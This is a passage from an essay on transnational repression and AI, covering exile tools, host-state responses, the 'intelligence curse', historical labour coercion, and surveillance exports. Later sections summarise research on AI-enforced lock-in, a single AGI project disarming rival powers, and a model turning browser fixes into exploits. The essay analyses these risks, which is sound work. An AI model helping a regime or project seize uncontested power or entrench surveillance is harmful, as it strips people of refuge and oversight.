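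### What exiles do with AI

Exiles use the same technology. The Syrian Archive, which Syrians and their colleagues run from Berlin, holds millions of videos of the war, many from accounts that platforms later deleted. It worked with the VFRAME project to train software that finds particular munitions in the footage, so investigators don't have to watch all of it. In 2024 the exiled Belarusian opposition put forward a chatbot as a candidate in the parliamentary election, arguing that nobody could arrest it. That year, Venezuelan news outlets used AI-generated presenters to read reports by journalists who were afraid to show their faces.

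Translation is probably the greatest help AI gives exiles. A small exile newsroom can now publish in English and German on the day a story breaks, and so reach the foreign voters and officials who decide on sanctions. But a government that wants to read everything in those languages gains as much, and it also has power over people back home, including exiles' relatives, whom AI can't protect from the police.

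### What host states did in 2025 and 2026

Protection therefore depends largely on the country where the exile lives, which can do a good deal when it tries. In October 2025 French police moved the founder of a Russian prisoners' rights group between safe houses until they arrested the men suspected of planning to kill him. The same month, an American court sentenced two Russian mob leaders to 25 years each for a plot to murder a journalist on Iran's behalf. Australia, France and Britain set up websites that tell people how to report threats. The leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies promised better monitoring, and the European Parliament called for sanctions, though neither step is binding.

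Police can guard only a few people. Britain has a task force and special police training, but in December 2025 a man assaulted a former adviser to Imran Khan, Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, outside the adviser's house. International law is also much less clear when nobody crosses a border, Harrison and Wisniak write. A Chinese policeman violates French sovereignty if he questions someone in Paris without permission, but may not if he sends her threats from Shanghai. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Silenced by Surveillance* argues that permissive norms about spying abroad help condone the practice.

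Governments sometimes expel diplomats. In October 2024 Canada expelled six Indian diplomats, including the high commissioner, over violence against Sikh separatists in Canada. India denied involvement and expelled six Canadians in return. By August 2025 the two countries had named new high commissioners. Also in August 2025, Australia expelled Iran's ambassador, but over arson attacks on Jewish targets rather than on exiles. Gorokhovskaia told AFP that sanctions for transnational repression also tend to fade, as they did after Khashoggi's murder. In the toy formula, this fading makes S, the loss from a foreign response, smaller than the initial reaction suggests.

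Thailand shows how the incentives for and against returning people who have fled can compare. In February 2025 it deported 40 Uyghur men to China, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai deputy foreign minister said the deportation had avoided Chinese retaliation. The United States barred the responsible Thai officials from getting visas. Over the following months, China pledged investment in Thai farming, vehicle manufacturing and data industries. In November Thailand sent a Montagnard activist back to Vietnam. The American visa policy did not cover that return because it was aimed at returns to China.

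The United States has also deported exiles to the countries they fled, whose governments then needed no AI to find them. In 2025 it deported two Russians, a dissident and an army deserter, and Russia arrested both when they landed. It also put dozens of Iranian asylum seekers on charter flights to Iran, including people who had joined the protests after Mahsa Amini's death. According to the Iranian American Legal Defense Fund, American officials had first let Iranian consular staff visit the detainees to persuade them to return. Another flight left in January 2026, after the mass shootings of protesters had begun there.

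Foreign pressure can also work in places with no history of helping other governments silence their critics abroad. Pousadela (2026), who took part in a human rights conference in Buenos Aires in August 2026, writes in *Transnational Repression* that the city legislature withdrew the venue days before the event because the Chinese ambassador had complained about the Uyghurs due to speak. The organisers held the conference at another venue.

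Most recorded incidents happen in countries that offer much less protection. Of the 126 in 2025, 69 were in South-East Asia or East Africa, 14 in Europe and ten in the Americas. Gorokhovskaia attributes this to immigration restrictions, which keep dissidents from getting far. Cambodians flee to Thailand and Russians to Turkey, where the authorities may be on good terms with the government they fled. Visa rules in rich countries thus make exiles easier to reach, as people fear AI will, by leaving them where the old methods still work.

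## What changes when a government needs fewer people?

A government that spends money to stop people at the border or pursue them abroad presumably thinks they matter. When people emigrate, the state loses their taxes, labour, military service and skills. The toy formula includes all of this in v, each person's yearly net value to the state. Advanced AI could change v by doing the work that people now do.

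History only partly supports the idea that rulers treat people better the more they need them.

### Scarce workers

The economist Evsey Domar tried to explain why Russian peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a century later in *The Causes of Slavery* (written in 1969, published in 1970). Moscow spent 50 of the years between 1492 and 1595 at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and taxes could not pay for its army. It gave its soldiers land instead, and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. But Russia had plenty of land and few peasants. After it began to conquer the Volga region in 1552, a peasant who disliked his landlord could move to better soil in the east. Magnates also lured peasants away with privileges that ordinary soldiers couldn't match. The soldiers wanted the government to stop peasants from moving, and it gradually did.

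Suppose a peasant on free land can grow 100 sacks of grain a year and needs 50 to live. A landlord who wants to hire him has to offer about 100, because the peasant would otherwise farm for himself, and that leaves the landlord with nothing. Giving the landlords legal ownership of all the land hardly helps them, because they bid against one another for workers until the wage is back near 100. The landlord can pay the peasant 50 and keep the rest only if the peasant may not leave. These numbers are invented, but Domar notes that Russian serfs survived while working for themselves half the time or less.

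The economist Evsey Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist at once, though any two of them can. Economics does not determine which one will be missing. The American North had free land and free farmers, but few landowners who did no work. Russia's government wanted such landowners, so the peasants lost their freedom.

England is a hard case for Domar's theory. The Black Death made labour scarce there after 1348, yet serfdom kept declining. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, Domar's critics argue that scarcity helped to end serfdom because vacant farms gave peasants somewhere else to go. Domar admitted that his theory was little use here and turned to a political explanation. The estates that had lost the most people probably wanted peasants to be free to move, so the landlords could not unite behind a ban. That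 is a guess, but it would explain both countries. Scarce workers do well when the people who want them compete for them, but badly when those people can combine to hold them. East Germany, for example, badly needed its doctors and built a wall to keep them.

Domar also asked what happens when workers are plentiful. Let Pf and Ps be what a free worker and a slave produce, and Wf and Ws what each costs. An owner gains by replacing slaves with free workers if

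Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws.

As the population grows and land runs short, the free wage Wf falls towards Ws, the cost of keeping a slave alive. The difference between them shrinks to nothing, so any advantage free workers have in output is enough to make owning people "pointless". The peasants, Domar writes, "become free provided they stay poor". Machines that did the same work could push Wf below Ws, because Ws must at least cover a slave's food. An owner would then lose money on every slave he kept. Domar did not consider that case, but landlords in the Scottish Highlands came to see their tenants as a similar loss.

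### The Highland landlords change their minds

In the late eighteenth century, most Highland landlords wanted their tenants to stay. They needed workers, especially to gather and burn kelp, a seaweed whose ash was used to make glass and soap. They also valued the prestige of a large following, and Britain wanted soldiers, according to *A study of the factors that assisted and directed Scottish emigration* (Cameron, 1971). The Duke of Gordon and several others cut rents to keep their tenants.

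Landlords also turned to the law. The Highland Society of Scotland, which had many influential members, lobbied for the Passenger Act of 1803. The Act allowed emigrant ships only one passenger for every two tons and made them carry a set amount of food. Conditions on board had often been appalling, so the Act probably saved lives, but it also raised the fare. In 1816 more than a hundred families complained to the Colonial Office that the Act was "fixing them to the soil". When a ship came to Skye for emigrants in 1811, one landlord suggested calling out the militia to stop it.

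In the 1820s kelp and cattle prices collapsed, after thousands of Highlanders had come home from the Napoleonic wars. Landlords now lobbied for emigration, and in 1827 Parliament lifted the restrictions on it. Tenants whose work had been essential twenty years earlier were now "redundant", a favourite word of the time that Auer quotes in *Emigration*. From 1851 landlords could borrow cheaply to ship them overseas.

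The cost of feeding tenants also changed their landlords' minds. After crop failures, landlords often had to support the people on their estates, and in the 1840s there was talk of a legal duty to relieve the able-bodied poor. Cameron thinks this was bound to make landlords eager to be rid of destitute tenants.

In 1851 Colonel Gordon of Cluny sent nearly 2,000 people from South Uist and Barra to Canada, by a Quebec newspaper's count. On arrival, 71 of them signed a statement that most had embarked willingly, on promises of work and land, but that constables had hunted down about twenty who fled to the hills. The statement appears in Electric Scotland's *The History of the Highland Clearances*, a fiercely partisan account. Hebridean Connections' *Conditions of Emigration from Lewis* reproduces a letter in which Quebec's emigration office told Gordon's agent that the colony could not maintain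 the "paupers and other unprofitable portions of the populations" whom others wanted out of Britain. Quebec had little power to back up this complaint about a refugee externality, since a British colony could hardly punish a British landlord. Canada fed the emigrants anyway and paid to send them inland.

The landlords were not a state, and Cameron finds that before 1840 evictions directly caused only a small proportion of emigration from the western Highlands. Still, within a generation landlords went from obstructing emigration to paying for it, and the main change over that time was that their tenants had become less valuable to them.

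### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to cause a similar change for whole populations. They argue that governments and companies that can use AI to do their work will lose their incentive to invest in people. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor growth and bad government.

Drago and Laine argue that a government looks after its people because they bring in revenue or because they can remove it, by voting or revolt. A government that wants more tax revenue has a reason to build schools, keep courts honest and let people start businesses. An oil state gets its revenue from oil, and needs only enough roads and trained staff to extract and export it. Drago and Laine think AI resembles oil more than it resembles the plough or the computer, because it takes enormous capital, a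 few firms and states will probably control it, and its owners can earn money from it without employing the public.

They also suggest that the curse is taking hold if other countries come to depend on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and about 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the average rich country, taxes on all companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022.

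People would still want some things from other people. Drago and Laine give the example of parents who prefer a human teacher, but they argue that the state would have no financial reason to pay for the school. They expect the curse to be worse than oil's for two reasons. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and AI could also replace soldiers and officials.

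According to a footnote in their essay, countries admit immigrants mainly because they are useful to the economy, and this reason would disappear if human work lost its value. Gibbon's fugitive could find a new patron because he had talents to offer. A fugitive whose talents no one needs may find every border closed, even in a world with two hundred governments.

### What oil states show

Hundreds of studies have tested the comparison's premise that oil is bad for government. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews them and finds strong evidence that oil keeps autocracies in power. Between 1960 and 1979, autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as those with it.

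Ross thinks the change came when governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, because foreign companies had previously taken much of the profit. A government can likewise live off AI only if it can collect the money. Most countries have no leading AI company. If foreign systems replaced their workers, their governments would lose tax revenue and gain little in return. A dictator in that position would have less to spend on police. His country might also lose the money that emigrants send home, if machines took their jobs abroad.

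Oil seems to help rulers partly by letting them tax less and hand out more, so that people make fewer demands. Ross describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. A simulated tax made people monitor their officials more closely, but a windfall did not. Some researchers doubt that the effect exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using data back to 1800, found that changes in oil income did not lead to changes in democracy. Ross, a party to this dispute, replies that their result disappears once the period after 1980 is treated separately, and that the amount of oil a country has matters more than yearly changes.

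*A political economy of human rights* (2013) argues that a government has less to lose by abusing people when it does not rely on them for revenue. In its data from many countries, states that relied on oil violated their people's physical safety more, whichever measure of oil it used. This is close to what the intelligence curse predicts. But Ross notes that oil also helps to cause civil wars in poorer countries, and governments at war tend to be more brutal, so not relying on taxpayers may explain only part of the difference.

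The evidence on emigration is much thinner. Economists disagree about whether natural wealth keeps skilled people at home or drives them away. Oil money does not seem to make rulers routinely expel their citizens. Drago and Laine compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats in oil states spend on the public when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a regime with drones and very good surveillance would have less reason to fear revolt and could cut that spending.

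Oil states have been harsher towards people outside the group they support. Saudi Arabia pushed out hundreds of thousands of Yemeni workers in 1990, when Yemen would not back the coalition against Iraq. Kuwait has recently narrowed the group itself. By mid-2025 it had revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marriage. The government called this a campaign against fraud and dual nationality. Revoking citizenship also saves money, because Kuwaiti citizens receive generous benefits, but nobody outside the government can say how much that influenced the decision.

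Norway is the standard counterexample. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person, and the public has benefited. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. Its voters could punish a government that neglected them, whether or not that government needed their taxes. Ross finds that oil has mixed effects on existing democracies and may even stabilize rich ones with strong institutions. So revenue from AI is probably most dangerous where rulers are already unaccountable. Drago and Laine accept Norway's example but call the path narrow.

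### When each departure saves money

In the first version of the toy calculation, 20,000 people left a repressive state, and each had been worth $2,000 a year to it. Now suppose that automation has cut their earnings and taxes while the state still pays for their clinics and pensions, so that v falls to −$500. The departures now change the government's yearly costs by

0.2 × 100,000 × (−$500) = −$10 million.

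If the chance of a foreign response costing $1 billion is still 5%, the total external cost falls from $90 million to $40 million ($50 million − $10 million). If the chance is only 1%, the total is zero. Any remaining restraint comes only from p · S, the expected cost of a foreign response.

The government's interest in its border also reverses. When v was positive, it gained by keeping people in. With v at −$500, it would gain most by getting rid of all 100,000, which would save it $50 million a year. That equals the expected penalty in the first year, and the saving would continue after the penalty ended. The government might still stop a general or a scientist from leaving, but it would have little reason to keep most other people in.

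Expulsion would again burden neighbouring states with refugees. Those states might have more reason to object than in the past, because automation in their own economies would leave little work to offer the refugees. But on Salehyan's figures, 100,000 refugees add only about 1.1 percentage points to the yearly chance that the host starts a dispute. Even if every dispute cost the expelling government $1 billion, the expected cost would be about $11 million a year, well below the $50 million it saves by expelling them.

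Neighbours could also pay a government to keep its people. If each refugee would cost the host country $1,500 a year, the host would gain by paying anything less than that, and the other government would gain from any payment above $500. Any payment between those amounts would leave both governments better off than expulsion would, which gives a ruler a reason to threaten expulsions he might not otherwise have planned. Greenhill describes this kind of coercion.

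A ruler can also stop spending on people, though, which is cheaper than expelling them. In this example v is negative only because the state still supports people, and a government that ended that support would save nothing more by expelling them. Equatorial Guinea's government, for example, mostly neglects its poor. Expulsion saves the most money where law, custom or fear of riots obliges a government to keep paying, and the Highland landlords were in roughly that position. A basic income for people who had lost their jobs would protect them from poverty, but it would also increase the saving from expelling them, which would mainly endanger groups without votes, such as foreign residents. Governments can also want people's land or shops, as Amin's allies did in Uganda, and v does not include this motive.

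### Who would become dispensable, and when

For some years AI may make certain people more valuable, because they do work that it cannot. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 are engineers worth $200,000 a year each to the state, and the other 99,000 are worth −$500 each. The average is still about +$1,500, but the government would be glad to lose 99% of them. It would probably hold back the engineers, as China seems to want to do with some of its AI researchers, and let the rest leave or push them out.

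General automation has not arrived. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 American layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, fewer than American employers make in an ordinary week. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies, mostly because employers hired fewer people, and Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports that AI is a possible cause.

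Drago and Laine expect a hiring freeze first, followed by layoffs that spread upwards through companies. They say regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow this down, and they expect robots to lag behind software. In the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago discusses another obstacle, workers' tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. A state could therefore still need nurses, builders and electricians long after it stopped needing most of its clerks.

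Governments also want people for reasons other than revenue. Highland chiefs liked having a following, dictators like crowds, and several governments now pay parents to have children, partly because they fear the nation will shrink. Such motives would probably protect many people whose work had lost its value, but they offer much less protection to a minority that the government does not count as part of the nation. Turkey, for example, wanted the 1923 population exchange with Greece even though it lost many of its merchants and craftsmen as a result.

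## Will there still be many independent states?

A minority that its own government no longer needs can hope to live under another one. That hope depends on the existence of many independent governments, and it could be lost in three ways. One state or bloc could become strong enough to dictate to all the others. States could merge into a world government, as Caplan and Somin feared. Or states could remain separate but adopt the same surveillance systems and share lists of the people they want back, so that crossing a border no longer helps much.

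Shared controls already exist in some places. Domination and merger would probably require much stronger AI than anyone has now, so the case for expecting them rests mostly on theory.

### Why lock-in needs a world without rivals

80,000 Hours took its idea of a dictator whose machines outlive him from *AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. With AGI, they argue, an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is feasible and leave open how likely it is.

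Finnveden and colleagues argue that governments have failed to last because foreigners intervened, leaders aged and died, new technology favoured new values, or subjects rebelled, and that AGI would deal with most of these causes. Computers could preserve a ruler's wishes unchanged by storing enough copies to detect and repair errors. AI systems would do every essential job, including soldiering, so nobody could bring the regime down by refusing to work. If the systems' own aims began to drift, the institution could ask a fresh copy of the original to settle the question, or ask many copies and take a majority vote. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of the steps that depend on the AI's loyalty, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the aims one intends.

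Loyal machines may not keep out a foreign army, though. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries destroyed it. So the claim is that such an institution would last until something outside it stopped it. To extend this to millions of years, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution has "uncontested military and economic dominance", for instance because most great powers agreed to set it up. Nobody has ever formed a world government, but they think this is weak evidence about whether anyone will, because it has not been technically possible for very long.

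Without that assumption the argument proves much less, since two AI-run dictatorships could each be safe from their own people and still destroy each other. The argument still weakens Caplan's dilemma, because AI officials with fixed aims would not lose faith when they saw freer countries. A regime that had replaced its officials with AI could tolerate free neighbours as long as they did not attack, and subjects who managed to get out could still flee to them.

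A regime with no neighbours would also have to worry about people leaving. Finnveden and colleagues think it could allow people a fair amount of freedom, but would have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction and from leaving. On a unified Earth, leaving means going into space, where fugitives could found a civilisation that later threatened the one they fled. The regime could not ignore such fugitives the way Tiberius ignored a knight who tried to flee to Parthia.

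Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme form of surveillance, with one AI watching each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that they think roughly matches or exceeds a human brain's. At that price, watching one person would cost $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion would cost about $700 trillion, around six times what the world produces annually. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between six and 300 per decade in the past. After a hundredfold fall, the total would be $7 trillion a year, more than double what all countries now spend on their armed forces. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would be enough.

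### World government by accident or by treaty

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from the research group Forethought, describes how dominance might come about without a war. Whoever first builds AGI decides whose instructions it follows. If the AGI then rapidly improved far beyond human ability, its owners might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, quickly raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building an equally capable AI. Other countries would then be only as independent as the owners allowed.

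The note treats a single AI project ending up in charge as one possibility among several, and its recommendations are tentative. How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, for how long, and whether the project needs outside help. A private company is the least likely to end up in charge, because its own government could seize it first. A government's project would be harder to stop, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until it shared its model.

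Forethought would rather have several democratic governments run the project together. It suggests a temporary agreement that they would have to renegotiate after some years, as members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Each member's share of the votes would be fixed so that no country could gain power by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The note argues against including every country, partly because 64% of people in a survey of 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

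Under this plan, several governments can oppose a member that turns authoritarian, which makes the project safer from the inside. But a coalition would be harder to restrain from the outside, because it would have fewer strong opponents and might include every country that makes an essential part of a chip. Someone persecuted in a member state would depend on the other members' votes. The plan's most helpful recommendation for her is to give countries outside the project large benefits and believable assurances that it will respect their sovereignty, since she would then still have somewhere to flee.

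States might also merge deliberately. Rivals often fail to reach a deal because neither trusts the other to keep it once the balance of power shifts. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. This could prevent wars, but it could also make it impossible for a state to withdraw. A system that can enforce a ban on weapons could also enforce the return of fugitives or guarantee them asylum. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the same methods could preserve democratic voting or basic rights, so a locked-in world would not have to be repressive.

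### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A leading country might not need to threaten anybody. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that if two countries grow at the same steady percentage, the richer one stays richer by the same ratio. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, and growth might speed up as the economy got bigger. The essay uses the formula

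Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k sets the pace.

Suppose two blocs that do not trade with each other have 60% and 40% of world output, and k is such that the larger starts out growing at 3% a year and the smaller at 2%. The larger bloc's share rises to 69% after 20 years, 86% after 30 and 98% after 33. Soon after that the formula gives infinite output, so it can describe growth only for a while.

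Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much, as the essay acknowledges. Trade is another obstacle, because countries that trade freely grow more or less as one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To avoid this, a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that much, and the essay suggests the United States alone might reach about 70% if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain.

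The hardest objection for Forethought to answer is that countries that are behind can copy technology the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. When a company sells access to its AI, other people can also train their own models on its answers. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI might end up instructing German workers in German factories, and the new machines would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks an alliance that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind would be the most likely to try this.

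A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, thinks it would get much harder to copy the leading country's research. Once AIs did all the research, no human would know the secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit. In the commenter's view, a head start of a few months might then be enough for the leader to outgrow the rest of the world, unless other countries attacked it or cut off its trade.

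### The spread of AI in late 2026

Nobody now has close to a monopoly on capable models. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

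Other estimates are a little longer. A Mozilla report from September put the gap at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In July the British government's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for Chinese models, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, sometimes by accident, so the shortest estimates may understate how far behind the open models are.

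Amodei's comparison of marines with medieval swordsmen assumed a gap of three years, and 93 days is about a twelfth of that. But if AI made research ten times faster, 93 days would contain as much progress as two and a half years do now. The comparisons of models also leave out those that companies have built but not released. And some of the catching up depends on the leaders selling access to their best models, and a government determined to dominate would stop those sales.

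Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips. On the index Mozilla uses, the best open model is three points behind the closed leader, but the best one that fits on a single server is about ten points behind.

Chips are much more concentrated than models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) catalogued 500 large AI computing clusters and found that, as of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their combined capacity and China about 15%. The catalogue covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total capacity, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their clusters, so the real gap could be smaller. China was still short of advanced chips in May 2026, according to *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*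 (Benson and Goldstein, 2026).

Many governments can get a good model, but only a few can train the best ones or run them for a whole population. This makes it harder for one state to dominate, but it also gives every repressive government useful tools. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an example from October 2026, in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A small state may soon be able to read its exiles' messages without a large intelligence service.

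### Chips, models and leverage

Advanced AI depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and the American company Nvidia designs many of them. Their home governments can therefore block sales to a repressive state, which in the toy formula raises S, the loss that a foreign response would cause.

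The strength of this hold depends on the product. A company can cut off a customer of a hosted model within minutes, as Anthropic did with the surveillance operations it found. Chips keep working for years after an embargo begins, though a government that wants to do more with AI will need more of them. Nobody can take back a model that someone has already downloaded.

The best evidence that withholding chips can slow repression comes from a leak of files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. Its researchers were studying how language models could combine people's locations, contacts and browsing into profiles and predict what "harmful" individuals would do next. In the 2024 files, Benson and Goldstein found the researchers discussing "GPU limitations" (GPUs are the chips that AI mostly runs on) and then moving towards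 older methods based on fixed databases of relationships. America had banned sales of its best chips to China in October 2022 and closed a loophole a year later.

This evidence comes from one company's files, and Chinese demand for chips was also soaring, so the embargo was not the only cause of the shortage. Benson and Goldstein, who want stricter controls, agree that China will find ways around them but argue that the delay is still worthwhile. Washington has since allowed some better chips to go to approved Chinese customers. Chinese companies ordered them at once, but Beijing blocked the orders, partly to help its own chipmakers. A government that turns down chips it badly needs probably won't treat its minorities better to get them. Much surveillance doesn't need these chips anyway, and the police platform in Xinjiang was flagging people by simple rules years before the embargo.

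Leverage also fails when another supplier is willing to sell. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), the Canadian company Sandvine supplied internet monitoring equipment to Pakistan until American sanctions pushed it to leave. The Chinese company Geedge then replaced it, and Pakistan kept its monitoring.

If there were only one supplier, an embargo would work much better, but the supplier's government would also have leverage over every customer. It could demand that they stop torturing prisoners, but also that they send back its dissidents or say nothing about how it treats people at home. Thailand returned Uyghurs to China because it feared retaliation, even though it didn't depend on China for its police computers. A government that got its phone network, cameras and AI from one country would find it even harder to refuse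 that country's demands.

### The trade in surveillance systems

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of who buys surveillance AI, but it covers 2008 to 2021 and first appeared as a working paper in 2023, so it predates the use of large language models for surveillance. It focuses mainly on facial recognition. Beraja, Kao and colleagues started from the sources of a 2019 report on AI surveillance, searched company websites, news and a financial database, and checked the results by hand. They found 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had the most export deals, 250, and the United States had 215.

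Autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than strong democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, beyond any difference in their purchases of other advanced technologies, such as robots. This comparison matters because China exports a lot of everything. American exports showed no such pattern. In a year when an autocracy or weak democracy had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI rose by roughly seven to ten percentage points. It did not rise in the years before the unrest, and strong democracies did not react to unrest in this way.

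The effect of the purchases is much less clear. Election quality fell further in countries that bought more Chinese systems during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the systems caused the decline. They think both may result from a government's decision to tighten control, and those governments also bought Chinese weapons in the same years. Election quality also seems to have fallen where such governments bought American systems, though that estimate is less certain. Of the 21 non-democracies that imported the most Chinese AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If the imports made no difference, the heavy importers would still have one or none of those six democratisations about 11% of the time by chance.

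*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) comes closer to showing an effect. It covers 153 projects by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, and estimates what would have happened in each country without a project by using data from countries that had not received one. In autocracies, internet filtering, shutdowns and monitoring of social media rose by 20% to 25% of the usual difference between an autocracy and a democracy, and arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of that difference. There was no clear or consistent effect in democracies.

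Unlike Beraja and colleagues, Carter and Carter found that Huawei's exports did not favour autocracies. Big, poor countries that already received Chinese aid got the most. Both studies may be right, because Huawei's projects were mostly ordinary telecoms equipment, which every government wants. The repression scores come from experts' judgements. Huawei also keeps many contracts secret, so some countries in the comparison group probably had its equipment too, which Carter and Carter think makes their estimates too low.

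The Geedge files are newer and show a closer relationship between seller and buyer. The research group InterSecLab found that the company had contracts with Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country it could not identify. Geedge's staff in China manage the systems remotely, and students at a Chinese state laboratory received data about the clients' internet users, according to Global Voices. Benson and Goldstein say the files do not show secret "backdoor" access to the data. This is consistent with InterSecLab's finding, because a company that openly runs a system doesn't need secret access. Software updates can give foreign clients features that the company first tested in China, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, so all five clients could get the same new method of control in the same week.

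Governments that use the same equipment will catch each other's dissidents only if they also share data and want to help, as Belarus does when it enforces Russia's exit bans. For about twenty years, China, Russia and several Central Asian states have also kept a common list of people they call terrorists, separatists and extremists through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

A little arithmetic shows why sharing matters so much. Suppose a dissident can enter five countries without a visa, and each has a 30% chance of being one that would hand her over. If the five governments decide independently, the chance that none of them is safe is

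0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%.

If they have all agreed to honour the same list or all to ignore it, the chance is 30%, more than a hundred times higher. The same five states are on the map in both cases. (She also has to find out which of them are safe, and that is not easy.)

### Signs that plurality is shrinking

The number of countries where a person fleeing a given government can enter and stay without being sent back is a more useful measure than the total number of states, which is not very informative. For Russians, these countries still include Georgia, Armenia, Serbia and Kazakhstan. If Kazakh or Armenian border guards began to enforce Russia's exit bans as Belarusian ones do, Russians would lose much of their freedom to leave, even though the number of states would be the same.

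Different signs would point to domination by one country or bloc. The gap between the best closed and open models would lengthen, especially on private tests, and the leading country would stop selling its best models and chips even to friendly states. One bloc's share of world output might rise well past half while it restricted trade with everyone else. A longer gap between models would be weak evidence by itself, because estimates of the gap depend so much on the choice of test.

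A merger of states would probably be public, since governments would have to sign something, and the withdrawal clause would show whether they were still independent. Members of an agreement to limit dangerous AI would remain independent if they could leave after a year's notice, but not if AI systems enforced the agreement and there was no way out. Common technical standards are a weaker sign of a merger. HRIC (2026), the monthly digital rights report of the group Human Rights in China, describes the launch of a new global AI alliance in July as part of China's growing influence over how countries govern AI, but a government could join the alliance and still give asylum to a Uyghur.
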